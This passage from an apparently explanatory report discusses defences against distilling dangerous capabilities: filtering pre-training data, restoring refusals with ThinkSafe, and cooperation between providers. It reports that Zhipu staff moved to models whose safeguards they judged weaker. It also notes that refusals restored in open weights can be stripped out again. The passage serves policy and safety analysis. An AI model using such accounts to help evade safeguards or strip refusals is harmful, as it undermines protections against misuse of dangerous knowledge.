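The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests on models of one size, none of which had learned to follow instructions. During distillation, a teacher's answers could put back some of what the filter removed, so the developer would have to filter those as well. Even that may not be enough if, as Anthropic reports, dangerous abilities can also come from answers that contain little biology. Nobody has published a test of whether such answers can give those abilities to a filtered base model.

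### Who has to cooperate

A provider can introduce defences without the distiller's help, but it needs other providers to do the same. According to Anthropic, after Zhipu gave up on Fable, its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Cloud platforms and services that resell access also have to watch for distillation campaigns. None of these defences affect a student model whose developer already has the answers, or one that learns from an open-weight teacher.

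Restoring refusals requires someone who wants the student model to refuse. A developer whose model lost its refusals by accident can use ThinkSafe to restore them at little expense. An online service could do the same for a model it hosts, which would protect its customers even if the original developer did nothing. People who make uncensored models have no reason to use ThinkSafe, and anyone with the weights can later remove the refusals it restored.

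Filtering depends on the company that trains the base model, because it can't be applied after pre-training. Once done, it doesn't require cooperation from anyone who later fine-tunes the model. A hobbyist who starts from a filtered base model and deletes every refusal from their training data still ends up with a model that knows little about the filtered subject.

The companies in the 2026 disputes mostly train their own base models, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu would have to filter the training data themselves. American providers can only limit what those companies learn from Claude or GPT. For skills such as programming, which no filter can remove without also removing ordinary usefulness, setting those limits is most of what the providers can do alone.
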